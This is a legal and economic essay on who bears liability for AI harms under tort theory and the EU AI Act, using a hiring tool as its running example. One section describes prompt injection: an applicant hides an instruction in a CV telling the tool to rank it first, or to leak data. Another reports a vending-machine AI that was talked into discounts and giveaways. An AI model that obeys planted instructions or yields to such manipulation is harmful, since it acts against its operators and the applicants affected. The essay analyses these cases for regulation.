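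Critics of blaming the user accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases that an AI had invented. A lawyer knows how to look up a case and charges clients for doing so, whereas a teenager using a companion app has no comparable way to check what it tells them. So even these critics consider who could have prevented the harm, and how easily.

### The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

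The legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory around the question of which party ought to carry a risk. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's 1970 book the most important in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law of compensation for wrongs. Calabresi wanted the law to minimise the total cost of accidents, including what people spend on avoiding them. This suggests putting the burden on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at least cost.

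Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) developed the idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* and contrasted it with the Learned Hand test for negligence. Under the Hand test, a court finds a defendant negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the court would decide only which party was best placed to make this comparison and act on it. That party would then pay for accidents, whether or not it was at fault, and decide for itself which ones were worth preventing.

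An example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter which party carries a risk. People use an AI product a million times a year, and it causes 100 harms of €10,000 each, for a total of €1 million. The developer could prevent 80 of these harms with a fix that costs €200,000 a year. Users could instead prevent 90 by checking every result, which would take €1 worth of their time per use.

| Who acts | Cost of the precaution | Harms prevented | Harm that remains | Total cost |
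|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | 0 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Users | €1,000,000 | 90 | €100,000 | €1,100,000 |
| Developer | €200,000 | 80 | €200,000 | €400,000 |

The users' checks cost €1 million and prevent €900,000 of harm, which leaves society €100,000 worse off than if nobody did anything. The developer's fix prevents less harm, €800,000, but costs only €200,000, so the developer should have the duty.

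Now suppose that the deployer knows which uses are risky and can check only those, for €100,000 a year, and that this also prevents 90 harms. The total falls to €200,000, half of what it was with the developer's fix, so the deployer becomes the best party to have the duty. The duty moves only because someone has thought of a better precaution, since the harm and its cause are the same as before.

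A label could easily lead to the worst choice here. If all 100 harms happened because users ignored the instructions, most people would call them misuse and tell users to be more careful, which is the only option that costs more than it saves. Checks by users would break even at 90 cents each, and would have to cost less than 10 cents each to be a better choice than leaving the risk with the deployer.

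Requiring every precaution at once can also waste money. Together, the deployer's check and the developer's fix would cost €300,000 and might prevent nearly all of the €1 million in harm. But once the deployer is checking, only €100,000 of harm remains, so adding the fix would cost at least twice what it could save. Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory* gives the example of fireproof paint. One coat costs $30 and cuts the expected cost of a fire from $100 to $10. A second coat costs another $30 and saves only $10, even though the two coats together cost $60 and save $100.

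If the law assigns a risk to the wrong party, a contract can sometimes correct the mistake. A developer liable for every harm would face a bill of €400,000 if it used its own fix, so it would do better to pay the deployer up to €300,000 to carry out the check. It could not make such a deal with thousands of separate users.

Even after the deployer runs its check, ten people still lose €10,000 each. If the deployer only has to take reasonable precautions, they bear those losses themselves. Under the strict liability that Calabresi and Hirschoff propose, the deployer would pay them. The deployer takes the same precautions under either rule, so the choice of rule here changes only who bears the losses.

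Calabresi and Hirschoff also argue that a manufacturer should not escape liability for misuse just by forbidding it. A warning not to use a lawnmower near rocks should not free the maker when a flying rock hits a passer-by, because people will predictably mow near rocks. But someone who drives the mower along a pavement should bear the risk, even if the manual never mentions pavements, because the use is so unusual that the driver can judge the danger better than the maker. They would therefore give much less weight to whether a use was forbidden than to who could foresee it and do something about it.

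On this test, the police would be more likely than Clearview to bear the loss in the Fargo case, because a detective can find out where a suspect was with a few hours' work and Clearview is not in a position to do so. Clearview's warning that its matches are only indicative would not settle the question.

Such judgements are easy in an example with four known options. The economist Rizzo, in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, objects that real courts cannot identify the cheaper cost avoider, because technology keeps changing, foreseeability is ambiguous and there is no objective measure of social cost. The invented case supports his first point, since one new precaution changed the answer. As for the last, it is hard to put a value in euros on five months in jail. Calabresi and Hirschoff claimed only that their test was easier than the Learned Hand test, which requires a court to find out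 both who could judge the precaution and whether it was worth taking.

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, makes the more basic objection that liability should depend on fairness between the two parties, and above all on whether each exposed the other to a similar risk. Lipps exposed neither the police nor Clearview to any risk. Yet the cost test would put the burden on people like her if the cheapest way to avoid false matches were for them to keep their photos off the internet, a result few would accept. Calabresi and Hirschoff answer that Fletcher's rule often leads to the same results as theirs, and that nobody has a complete theory of what people deserve. They do accept that a society may choose a liability rule for its effect on who ends up richer or poorer. This makes their test a better guide to who should take precautions than to who should bear the loss.

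### Who knows enough to act

The deployer's check took little effort because the deployer knew which uses were risky. People who want deployers to carry more of the burden often cite this kind of knowledge. AI Singapore, a national research programme, brought together people from industry, government and universities to discuss how developers and deployers should share responsibility, with funding from Google's charitable arm. Norhashim reports in *AI Governance Roundtable #1* that deployers have a distinctive view of the risks in their own sector because they deal directly with users.

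Participants argued by analogy. If a model is like a raw material, its developer is responsible for its general quality but not for each product made from it. If it is more like a specialised component, the developer has made design choices that no one else fully understands, and a consumer might trace a fault back up the production line. Participants also compared the developer to a university, which is not responsible for what its graduates do. This comparison fails in an important respect, because a model, unlike a graduate, cannot be held responsible for its actions.

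Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, agree that users understand their own use best. They often use "user" to mean a firm such as a bank, which the AI Act would call a deployer. But such a firm may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the supply chain, because a supplier may keep them confidential or be unaware of them. Some risks come only from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, so nobody could find them by examining one part, and no single party sees the whole chain.

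Fraser and Suzor, cited by Reed and colleagues, argue that a party can sensibly be held accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. In a long supply chain, the developer may know about a flaw while a deployer, such as a bank, controls the use in which the flaw does damage.

### Duties by category or by control

A legislator could assign each category of harm to one party, for example data problems and robustness to developers and misuse to users. Everyone would then know their duties before anything went wrong, so firms could hire specialists, budget for tests and buy insurance. Norhashim reports that deployers who are unsure what the rules require press developers for more information than they need. Banks, which know that they are directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems, negotiate specific terms with developers.

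The alternative is to ignore the label and ask who had control or knowledge in the particular case. Reed and colleagues favour a version of this for regulated industries. The firm that uses the AI would keep the main responsibility, but regulators would also consider each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. They argue that otherwise one party becomes liable for things it could neither know about nor change. However, these four criteria can point to different parties, and a supplier may not learn how a regulator weighs them until after the harm.

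Calabresi and Hirschoff saw the choice between general rules and case-by-case decisions as one of degree. Courts hold firms that use explosives liable with almost no exceptions. A victim could occasionally have avoided the harm more cheaply, but finding those cases would cost more than it was worth. With ordinary products, courts presume that the manufacturer was best placed to prevent the harm, but let it show that a particular user was better placed. For injuries at work, legislators set one rule for everyone, and an employer is liable even if it warned the worker that a machine was dangerous.

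By that reasoning, a fixed category suits an AI harm when the same party can nearly always prevent it most cheaply. Copyright in training data is a plausible example because users have no say in what a developer collects. Misuse is a poor example because, depending on the product, the best precaution may be a filter in the model, a check by the deployer or restraint by the user. The law can also get information from one party to another without shifting the duty. If a developer tells a deployer where a model tends to fail, the deployer can work out which uses to check.

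## The EU AI Act on data, robustness and oversight in high-risk systems

The AI Act gives each role fixed duties and requires the parties to exchange information. The provider of a high-risk system must build it to certain standards and explain it to the deployer, who must use it as explained and report problems. When such a system causes harm, a regulator has to find out which duty someone neglected, which often depends on whether the fault lay in the data, the software or the supervision.

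A system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a product that EU law requires an outside body to check, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes face recognition, exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a recruitment use.

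A provider can argue that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. This exception never covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, so a tool that ranks applicants would almost certainly stay high-risk. The provider makes the assessment itself and must document it. Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The lawyer Horion told Pinsent Masons that the provider's decision can also affect other firms along the value chain.

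### When the duties start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but six days before that date an amending regulation postponed them. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for those uses, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm William Fry reports in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems* that the Commission justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards, official guidance and the bodies that will check systems were not ready, and considers this justification defensible.

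Many older systems will be exempt even then. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2026 without taking on a deployer's duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

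Other parts of the Act already apply. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The transparency duties in Article 50, which include marking AI-generated content, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 4 also requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, but not to guarantee any particular level. An employer that has taught its recruiters nothing about their ranking tool may therefore already be in breach. Data-protection and equality law also continue to apply.

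The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting under that article, which lawmakers did not postpone. But Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk. Until December 2027, a provider can therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk and that it has nothing to report.

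### What providers must do

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments changed the dates much more than these duties and left the wording of Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15 unchanged.

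Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, add any risks that later monitoring reveals, and take measures against them. It must first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as that is technically feasible, and cannot rely on a warning in the manual instead. It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them.

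The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a recruiter ignores a fair ranking and hires her friends, the provider has not failed in its risk management.

Article 10 covers the data sets used to train, validate and test a model. The data must suit the system's intended purpose, represent the people on whom deployers will use the system, and have as few errors and gaps as possible. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, take measures against them, and consider what the data are supposed to measure. This last duty matters in hiring because old recruitment records show whom managers chose, not necessarily who would have done the job best.

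A provider checking for bias may need information that data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. The 2026 amendments moved the permission to use such data into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, under strict safeguards. A provider could check whether its tool disadvantages women without relying on Article 4a, because sex is not a specially protected category. It might need Article 4a to check how the tool treats people who stopped work because of illness, since health data is specially protected.

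Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions covering the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or security. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include its performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data. The provider must describe the oversight measures too, so a deployer that supervises the system badly may be able to show that the provider did not explain how to supervise it.

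Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can supervise them effectively. The person supervising a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output, stop the system, and stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The provider can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for the police. A similar rule in Fargo could have required two people to verify the match with Angela Lipps.

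Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within it or its surroundings, and it must withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit its weaknesses. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions. Words such as "appropriate" and "possible" leave much undecided. European standards bodies will fill in the detail, according to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of explainable AI in a hospital.

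### What deployers must do

A deployer's main duties are in Article 26, which the 2026 amendments also left unchanged. It must take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them.

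If a deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. For example, an employer that noticed its hiring tool rejecting nearly everyone with a career break could not keep using it just because the instructions allowed it.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The assessment covers the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the plans for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. A city council would need one for a hiring tool, but an ordinary private employer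 would not. The amendments let deployers reuse overlapping parts of a data-protection assessment.

### Who reports a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority. An incident is serious if the AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a hiring tool could count as such a breach. The definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning", so the duty to report does not depend on whether the cause is classified as data, robustness or misuse.

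The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first and then the authorities.

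The provider must then investigate, so it has the first chance to explain what went wrong, and it has an interest in finding that the employer entered bad data or ignored the manual. The Act offers some protection against a self-serving account. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later inquiries into the cause, and the deployer sends its own notice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists accountability for providers and, "to a certain extent", users as one aim of reporting. "Users" here probably means deployers, since the clerk who operates the system has no duty to report under Article 73.

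### One hiring tool under five labels

Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool places people with career breaks near the bottom. Many of them took time off because they were ill or caring for children. An investigator could describe the failure in at least five ways.

| Label | What happened | Article | Duty-holder | Evidence a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
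| Training-data problem | The model learned from old hiring decisions in which managers had passed over people with breaks | 10 | Provider | The data sets, the provider's own check for bias, and scores for pairs of CVs that differ only in the break |
| Input-data problem | The employer's application form turned breaks into missing experience | 26(4) | Deployer, as far as it controls the input | The original CVs, the records that reached the tool, and the instructions on input data |
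| Robustness failure | The software misread CVs with gaps between dates | 15 | Provider | Test results, the accuracy that the provider declared, and a rerun of the affected CVs |
| Use outside the instructions | The provider specified graduate jobs, but the employer ranked experienced nurses | 26(1) | Deployer | The instructions, the sales material, and records of the jobs for which the tool ran |
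| Weak oversight | Recruiters accepted every ranking without reading the CVs | 14 for design, 26(2) for staffing | Provider and deployer | The screens that recruiters saw, their training and authority, and how often they overruled the tool |

The provider is responsible whether a problem is labelled "training data" or "robustness", although the technical faults are quite different. If the problem is labelled "input data" instead, the duty moves to the deployer.

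Each row also describes different events. A regulator that knew all the facts could apply the articles without the labels, and might find that several rows were true at once. The label matters more at the start of an inquiry, when the regulator has only a complaint from a rejected applicant and must decide which company to investigate and what to ask for.

The category given to a risk can also affect which regulator investigates. If one firm developed both a hiring tool and the general-purpose model inside it, the 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of that firm's compliance. The firm must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes. An independent employer that uses the tool remains under the national authority, so a complaint about the employer's inputs would go there, while a complaint about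 training data would go to the AI Office.

Under Article 74, authorities can get full access to a provider's training, validation and testing data where they need it. They can see source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Deployers must cooperate as well, but their records may be deleted sooner, because logs must be kept for at least six months while providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. The Act also lists minimum contents for the logs of face-recognition systems but not for those of hiring tools, so a hiring tool's log may not include the CV that a recruiter saw.

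If an applicant complained after a year, the provider would still have its documents, but the employer might have deleted its records of what it entered and who checked the result. A regulator could then find it easier to prove a training-data problem than an input-data problem, regardless of which had done more harm.

When a national authority restricts or withdraws an AI system and notifies the rest of the EU, Article 79 of the Act requires it to indicate whether the reason was a banned practice, a failure to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, a shortcoming in technical standards, or a breach of the transparency rules. The list does not include a deployer's breach of its duties under Article 26. The omission makes sense for a procedure that removes products from the market, but anyone who used the notifications to count the causes of AI harm would miss most failures by deployers.

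### Training data or input data?

To separate the two sources of bias, a regulator could take a set of CVs, make copies that differ only by a two-year break, and enter both sets directly into the tool. It could then repeat the test through the employer's application form. If the documents do not show whether someone has broken equality law, Article 77 lets a national equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system.

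Suppose, with invented numbers, that CVs without a career break score 70 on average. CVs with a break score 62 when the regulator enters them directly into the tool and 52 when they pass through the employer's form. The tool itself then accounts for eight points of the loss and the form for another ten, so both companies would have part of the loss to explain.

The provider might share responsibility for the ten points. If it knew that missing years would lower the score, it should have said so in its instructions, and a more robust tool might have flagged the incomplete records. The eight points need more investigation too, because they could come from biased training data or a fault in how the software reads dates.

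The duty on input data has limits. If applicants upload their CVs to the provider's own website, the employer may not control the input. The requirement of "sufficiently representative" data is also hard to apply to one person's CV, which cannot represent a population. And when a CV shows a career break, that information is usually accurate, so the bias lies in how the tool uses it rather than in the input.

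The Act defines training data and input data by how they are used, regardless of who supplied them. Training data adjust a model's internal settings, while the system uses input data to produce an output. Suppose the employer gives the provider a spreadsheet of people it hired in the past, nearly all of them without career breaks. If the provider uses the spreadsheet to retrain the model, it is training data and the provider must meet the standards of Article 10. If the employer instead attaches it to each request as a list of good examples, the model's settings do not change, so the spreadsheet is input data and the employer is responsible for its quality.

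Applicants could suffer the same bias in both cases, and the employer chose the same unrepresentative examples in both. Article 26(4) covers that choice only in the second case, unless the retraining changes the system so much that the employer takes over the provider's role. The difference is not arbitrary, because the provider handled the data only in the first case.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system may follow them instead of its operator's. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction in a CV for the hiring tool to rank it first. This one set of facts supports three labels, unlike the career-break case, where the facts differed across the five versions.

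One can call a prompt injection in an applicant's CV a security failure by the provider. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", though it does not mention prompt injection by name. It also refers to "unauthorised third parties". A provider might object that the applicant was authorised because the employer had invited them to submit a CV, but that invitation did not give the applicant permission to instruct the software.

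A successful attack would not by itself prove that the provider had broken the law, because Article 15 requires only solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. The regulator would need to know what the provider had tested and which safeguards were available. Under the 2026 amendments, authorities must also treat a system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions under the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products.

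The applicant's trick is misuse in the ordinary sense, but the AI Act gives job applicants no duties, so criminal law or the employer's own rules would have to deal with the applicant. An investigator who looked no further than the applicant's misuse would find nobody answerable under the Act, even if the provider had never tested for such an obvious trick.

The case for blaming the deployer is stronger when the tool can do more than rank CVs. If the employer had let it read personnel files and send emails, a hidden instruction might lead to a leak of private data. In CoSAI's framework, that access is the employer's responsibility. Article 26 has no specific rule on access, but a regulator could more easily show that the employer breached it if the provider's instructions for use had required the employer to restrict access. If those instructions omitted a known danger, the provider may have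 broken Article 13. Data-protection law separately requires the employer to keep personal data secure.

### Do the roles fit real systems?

Critics object that two fixed roles do not match how organisations build and use AI. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) assess a real recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation and write that the line between provider and deployer is "rarely clear-cut". Organisations adapt systems after delivery, some both develop and use them, and the documentation may not describe what staff do. A documented human check can come at a point where it has little effect on the decision.

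The proposed method draws the whole decision as a network of information and the steps that transform it. For the hiring tool, a CV becomes a set of data fields, then a score, a place in a ranking and finally a decision about an interview. An assessor can look for the first step at which a career break wrongly changes the result and ask who controls that step. The method also separates a bias from its impact, since a biased score that no recruiter used would not affect applicants.

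This should help in choosing between the rows of the table, though it requires access to both companies, and the paper focuses more on how the method worked than on what the assessment found. Brännström and colleagues would keep the two roles and accept that the split reflects real differences in access, expertise and control.

Hummel and colleagues, who studied software that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care, argue that the Act includes too little about the people who make such decisions and the people affected by them. Neither the clinician nor the recruiter has a separate legal role under the Act. Employers must provide training, authority and support to the person in charge of oversight, and people affected by a decision can complain to an authority under Article 85. But the Act does not set out a recruiter's duties to an applicant.

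The person who oversees the system could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Article 26 tells the deployer to appoint this person, and Article 14 lists what they must be able to do. McClune (2026) therefore goes too far in *AI’s human in the loop means you* when she complains that nobody says who this person is or how to enforce the requirement. Her complaint is fairer about practice, because the Act does not say how many CVs one recruiter may supervise in an hour, and an employer could appoint a competent person but leave them no time to question the tool's output.

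Defenders of the Act can reply that its duties overlap on purpose. The provider must design the system with the deployer's likely knowledge and training in mind, and must explain it well enough for the deployer to meet its obligations. Article 14 divides oversight between measures that the provider builds in and measures that the deployer carries out. The provider's monitoring uses deployers' reports, and when a risk appears, the provider must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it. This overlap helps when one firm has the knowledge and another has the control.

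The overlap also makes the choice of label less important. A finding that recruiters trusted the tool too much does not clear a provider whose interface encouraged them to. Nor do biased training data excuse an employer that ignored obvious signs of bias. The European Commission has yet to explain how it would divide responsibility in such cases. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines.

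The arrangement depends heavily on the quality of the provider's instructions. Deployers monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if those instructions omit career breaks, an employer could follow them carefully and never think to check. The provider might also have met every standard that applied to its data and tests. In such cases, Article 82 lets an authority order the relevant company to remove a risk even though the system complies with the Act. The order would protect future applicants, but it would not provide jobs or compensation to those the tool had already ranked down.

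## The EU AI Act on misuse, general-purpose models and banned uses

The duties of the provider of a high-risk AI system depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider itself states. Article 3 of the AI Act distinguishes this purpose (point 12) from reasonably foreseeable misuse (point 13). It has no term for uses that a provider could not reasonably have predicted.

Suppose a provider sells a tool that ranks applicants for graduate jobs. An employer that ranks graduates with it is using it as intended. An employer that also ranks experienced nurses with it is misusing it, but this misuse is foreseeable because a firm that has paid for the tool will be tempted to use it for every vacancy. If a landlord uses the tool to choose tenants, the provider probably could not have foreseen it.

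The provider has the most duties for the use on graduate jobs, where it must identify the risks, test the tool for that use and reduce the risks. For the misuse on nurses, it must estimate the risks, warn deployers of circumstances in which the misuse could do harm, and design human oversight with it in mind. It has no duties in advance for the landlord's use. But it must evaluate new risks that its monitoring reveals, so once it learns that a few landlords are using the tool this way, it can no longer call that use unforeseeable.

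In the text of Article 9 that Osborne Clarke marked up, a provider must eliminate or reduce the risks from both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse as far as technically feasible. An earlier paragraph is awkwardly worded, because it requires measures against the risks identified for the intended purpose, but the step that mentions foreseeable misuse only requires the provider to estimate and evaluate risks. A provider could argue that it has to study the misuse but not prevent it, though the requirement to reduce both kinds of risk makes this argument weak.

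A misuse can become foreseeable quickly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office, where employees talked the model into steep discounts. Months later, an improved version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Anthropic may not have foreseen the first manipulation, but by then it should have expected journalists to try the same thing. Article 9 would not apply to a vending machine, which is not a high-risk system, but the same reasoning would apply to a hiring tool, which is.

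### How far a provider can define misuse

A provider can change which uses count as misuse by editing its own documents. If it adds "not for nursing posts" to the instructions, an employer that uses the software to rank nurses breaks its duty to follow them, even though the software hasn't changed.

This power has limits. The intended purpose also depends on the provider's sales material and statements. If the manual excludes nursing jobs but the sales staff demonstrate the tool to hospitals, a regulator could conclude that the intended purpose includes nursing. Forbidding a use also does not make it unforeseeable, as Calabresi and Hirschoff argued in the case of people who mow near rocks.

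The limit on foreseeable misuse is much weaker for general products, because Article 9 covers only high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, that classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The developer of a general chatbot may know that recruiters paste CVs into it, but that knowledge alone does not make it high-risk.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding, repurposing or substantially modifying a system. In the case of rebranding, a contract can assign the provider's obligations differently. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose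 for which the system was assessed.

An employer that retrains its hiring tool on its own past recruits may remain a deployer if the original provider planned for the retraining. If the original provider did not plan for it and the retraining affects the tool's compliance with the Act, the employer becomes the provider.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, though it must help the new one. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, the system's known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. It seems fair not to make a firm support a use it ruled out, but any developer can easily add such a sentence to its terms, and the new provider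 then loses its right to information it needs.

A separate rule covers firms that modify a general-purpose model itself, for instance by training it further on their own data. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties as a model provider then cover only the modification. The one-third threshold is indicative.

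Few employers would come near the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, which puts the threshold at 10²⁵. An employer then trains the model further on 10,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. If the model has 100 billion adjustable parameters, a common rule of thumb (six calculations per parameter per token) puts the further training at 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, less than a millionth of the threshold. The employer could therefore become the provider of a high-risk hiring system without becoming the provider of the model inside it.

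### A chatbot that screens applicants

Suppose a haulage company pays for a general chatbot to help its staff write emails. The HR manager then connects it to the inbox for job applications and gives it standing instructions to score every applicant's CV out of 100, without anyone retraining the model.

Once the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the company's position will depend largely on what the chatbot's developer wrote about hiring.

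| The developer's documents | Provider of the screening tool | What the developer owes the company under these rules |
|---|---|---|
| They advertise the chatbot for ranking applicants | The developer | Everything a high-risk provider owes a deployer |
| They do not mention hiring | Probably the haulage company, because it changed the purpose | Documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing |
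| They clearly rule out high-risk uses | The haulage company | No cooperation under Article 25(2) |

If the haulage company is the provider, it must manage the tool's risks, document how the tool works, design the human oversight and assess whether the tool conforms to the Act. As the deployer, it must also train the recruiters who supervise the tool. A company that thought it had bought a writing assistant may not know it has any of these duties.

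The second row is the least certain. A regulator could decide that by marketing its chatbot for "any office task", a developer has included hiring in the intended purpose. It is also unclear how much a deployer must do to change a system's purpose. Connecting the chatbot to the inbox seems enough. It would be odd to require a company to produce a provider's full technical documentation because one recruiter pasted in a single CV and asked for an opinion, but Article 25 sets no minimum.

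The company may also be able to get information through Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or system inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. The exemption for free, open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. However, a developer that forbids the use of its model in hiring is unlikely to sign an agreement to support that use.

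### What developers of general-purpose models owe

A general-purpose model can do so many things that its intended purpose is a poor guide to its risks. The Act therefore has separate rules for such models, which apply whether or not a product built on them is high-risk. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations
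- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose a *systemic risk*, meaning a large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Office has been enforcing the Act with national authorities since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

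A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse, whereas the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. Signatories must always assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Under the Code, developers are expected to prevent even clear misuse by users, such as asking a model for help with a bioweapon. The Code has limited legal force, and signing it does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act.

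The Code also divides responsibility within a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. If an investigator later calls an incident a governance failure, this allocation should help them identify whose job it was to act, not just which company was responsible.

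### Legal duties without the information to meet them

A firm that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model is legally responsible for the finished system, including parts it cannot inspect. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a bank's software and compliance teams in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They considered a recruitment system that extracts information from CVs, converts it into numbers, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist for a human recruiter. A general-purpose model from another company does several of these steps without further training.

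Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 into a list of questions that the builder of such a system should be able to answer. They conclude that the builder would struggle to get the technical information needed to show compliance, both before and after the product goes on sale. Developers of closed models keep some of this information secret. Open models are easier to inspect, but it can still be hard to explain how they reach a result.

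Article 10, for example, requires training data to be suitable and examined for bias. The bank did not collect the model's training data and may have only the developer's description of it. It can run its own tests, such as comparing the scores of CVs that differ only by a career break. These tests could reveal a bias, but not whether it came from the training data. The bank would then know to stop using the model, but it might not know enough to repair it or to prove that it had met Article 10.

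This evidence comes from a legal analysis of a hypothetical system, made with one bank. No one can yet count the firms that tried to comply and failed, because the high-risk duties have not started. But the problem arises because many firms build on closed models that they did not train. Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to widen the gap, and argue that requiring disclosure does not solve the problem of responsibility split among many parties.

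If the builder lacks the information to explain a score, the employer that buys the system will find it hard to supervise it, and a rejected applicant will find it hard to challenge the score. A regulator might then record weak oversight by the employer, although the cause was that the model's developer had not shared the information.

### Practices that are banned outright

Article 5 bans some practices, so a provider of a banned system cannot defend it by pointing to careful instructions. Most of the original bans depend on a system's purpose, its effect or how it works. A provider may not market a system for inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It also may not market one that uses deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, even if distortion was not the aim.

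The Act also bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security-camera footage. If a case like Angela Lipps's arose in the EU, Clearview might therefore have to defend its database of scraped photos before anyone asked whether the police had misused a match.

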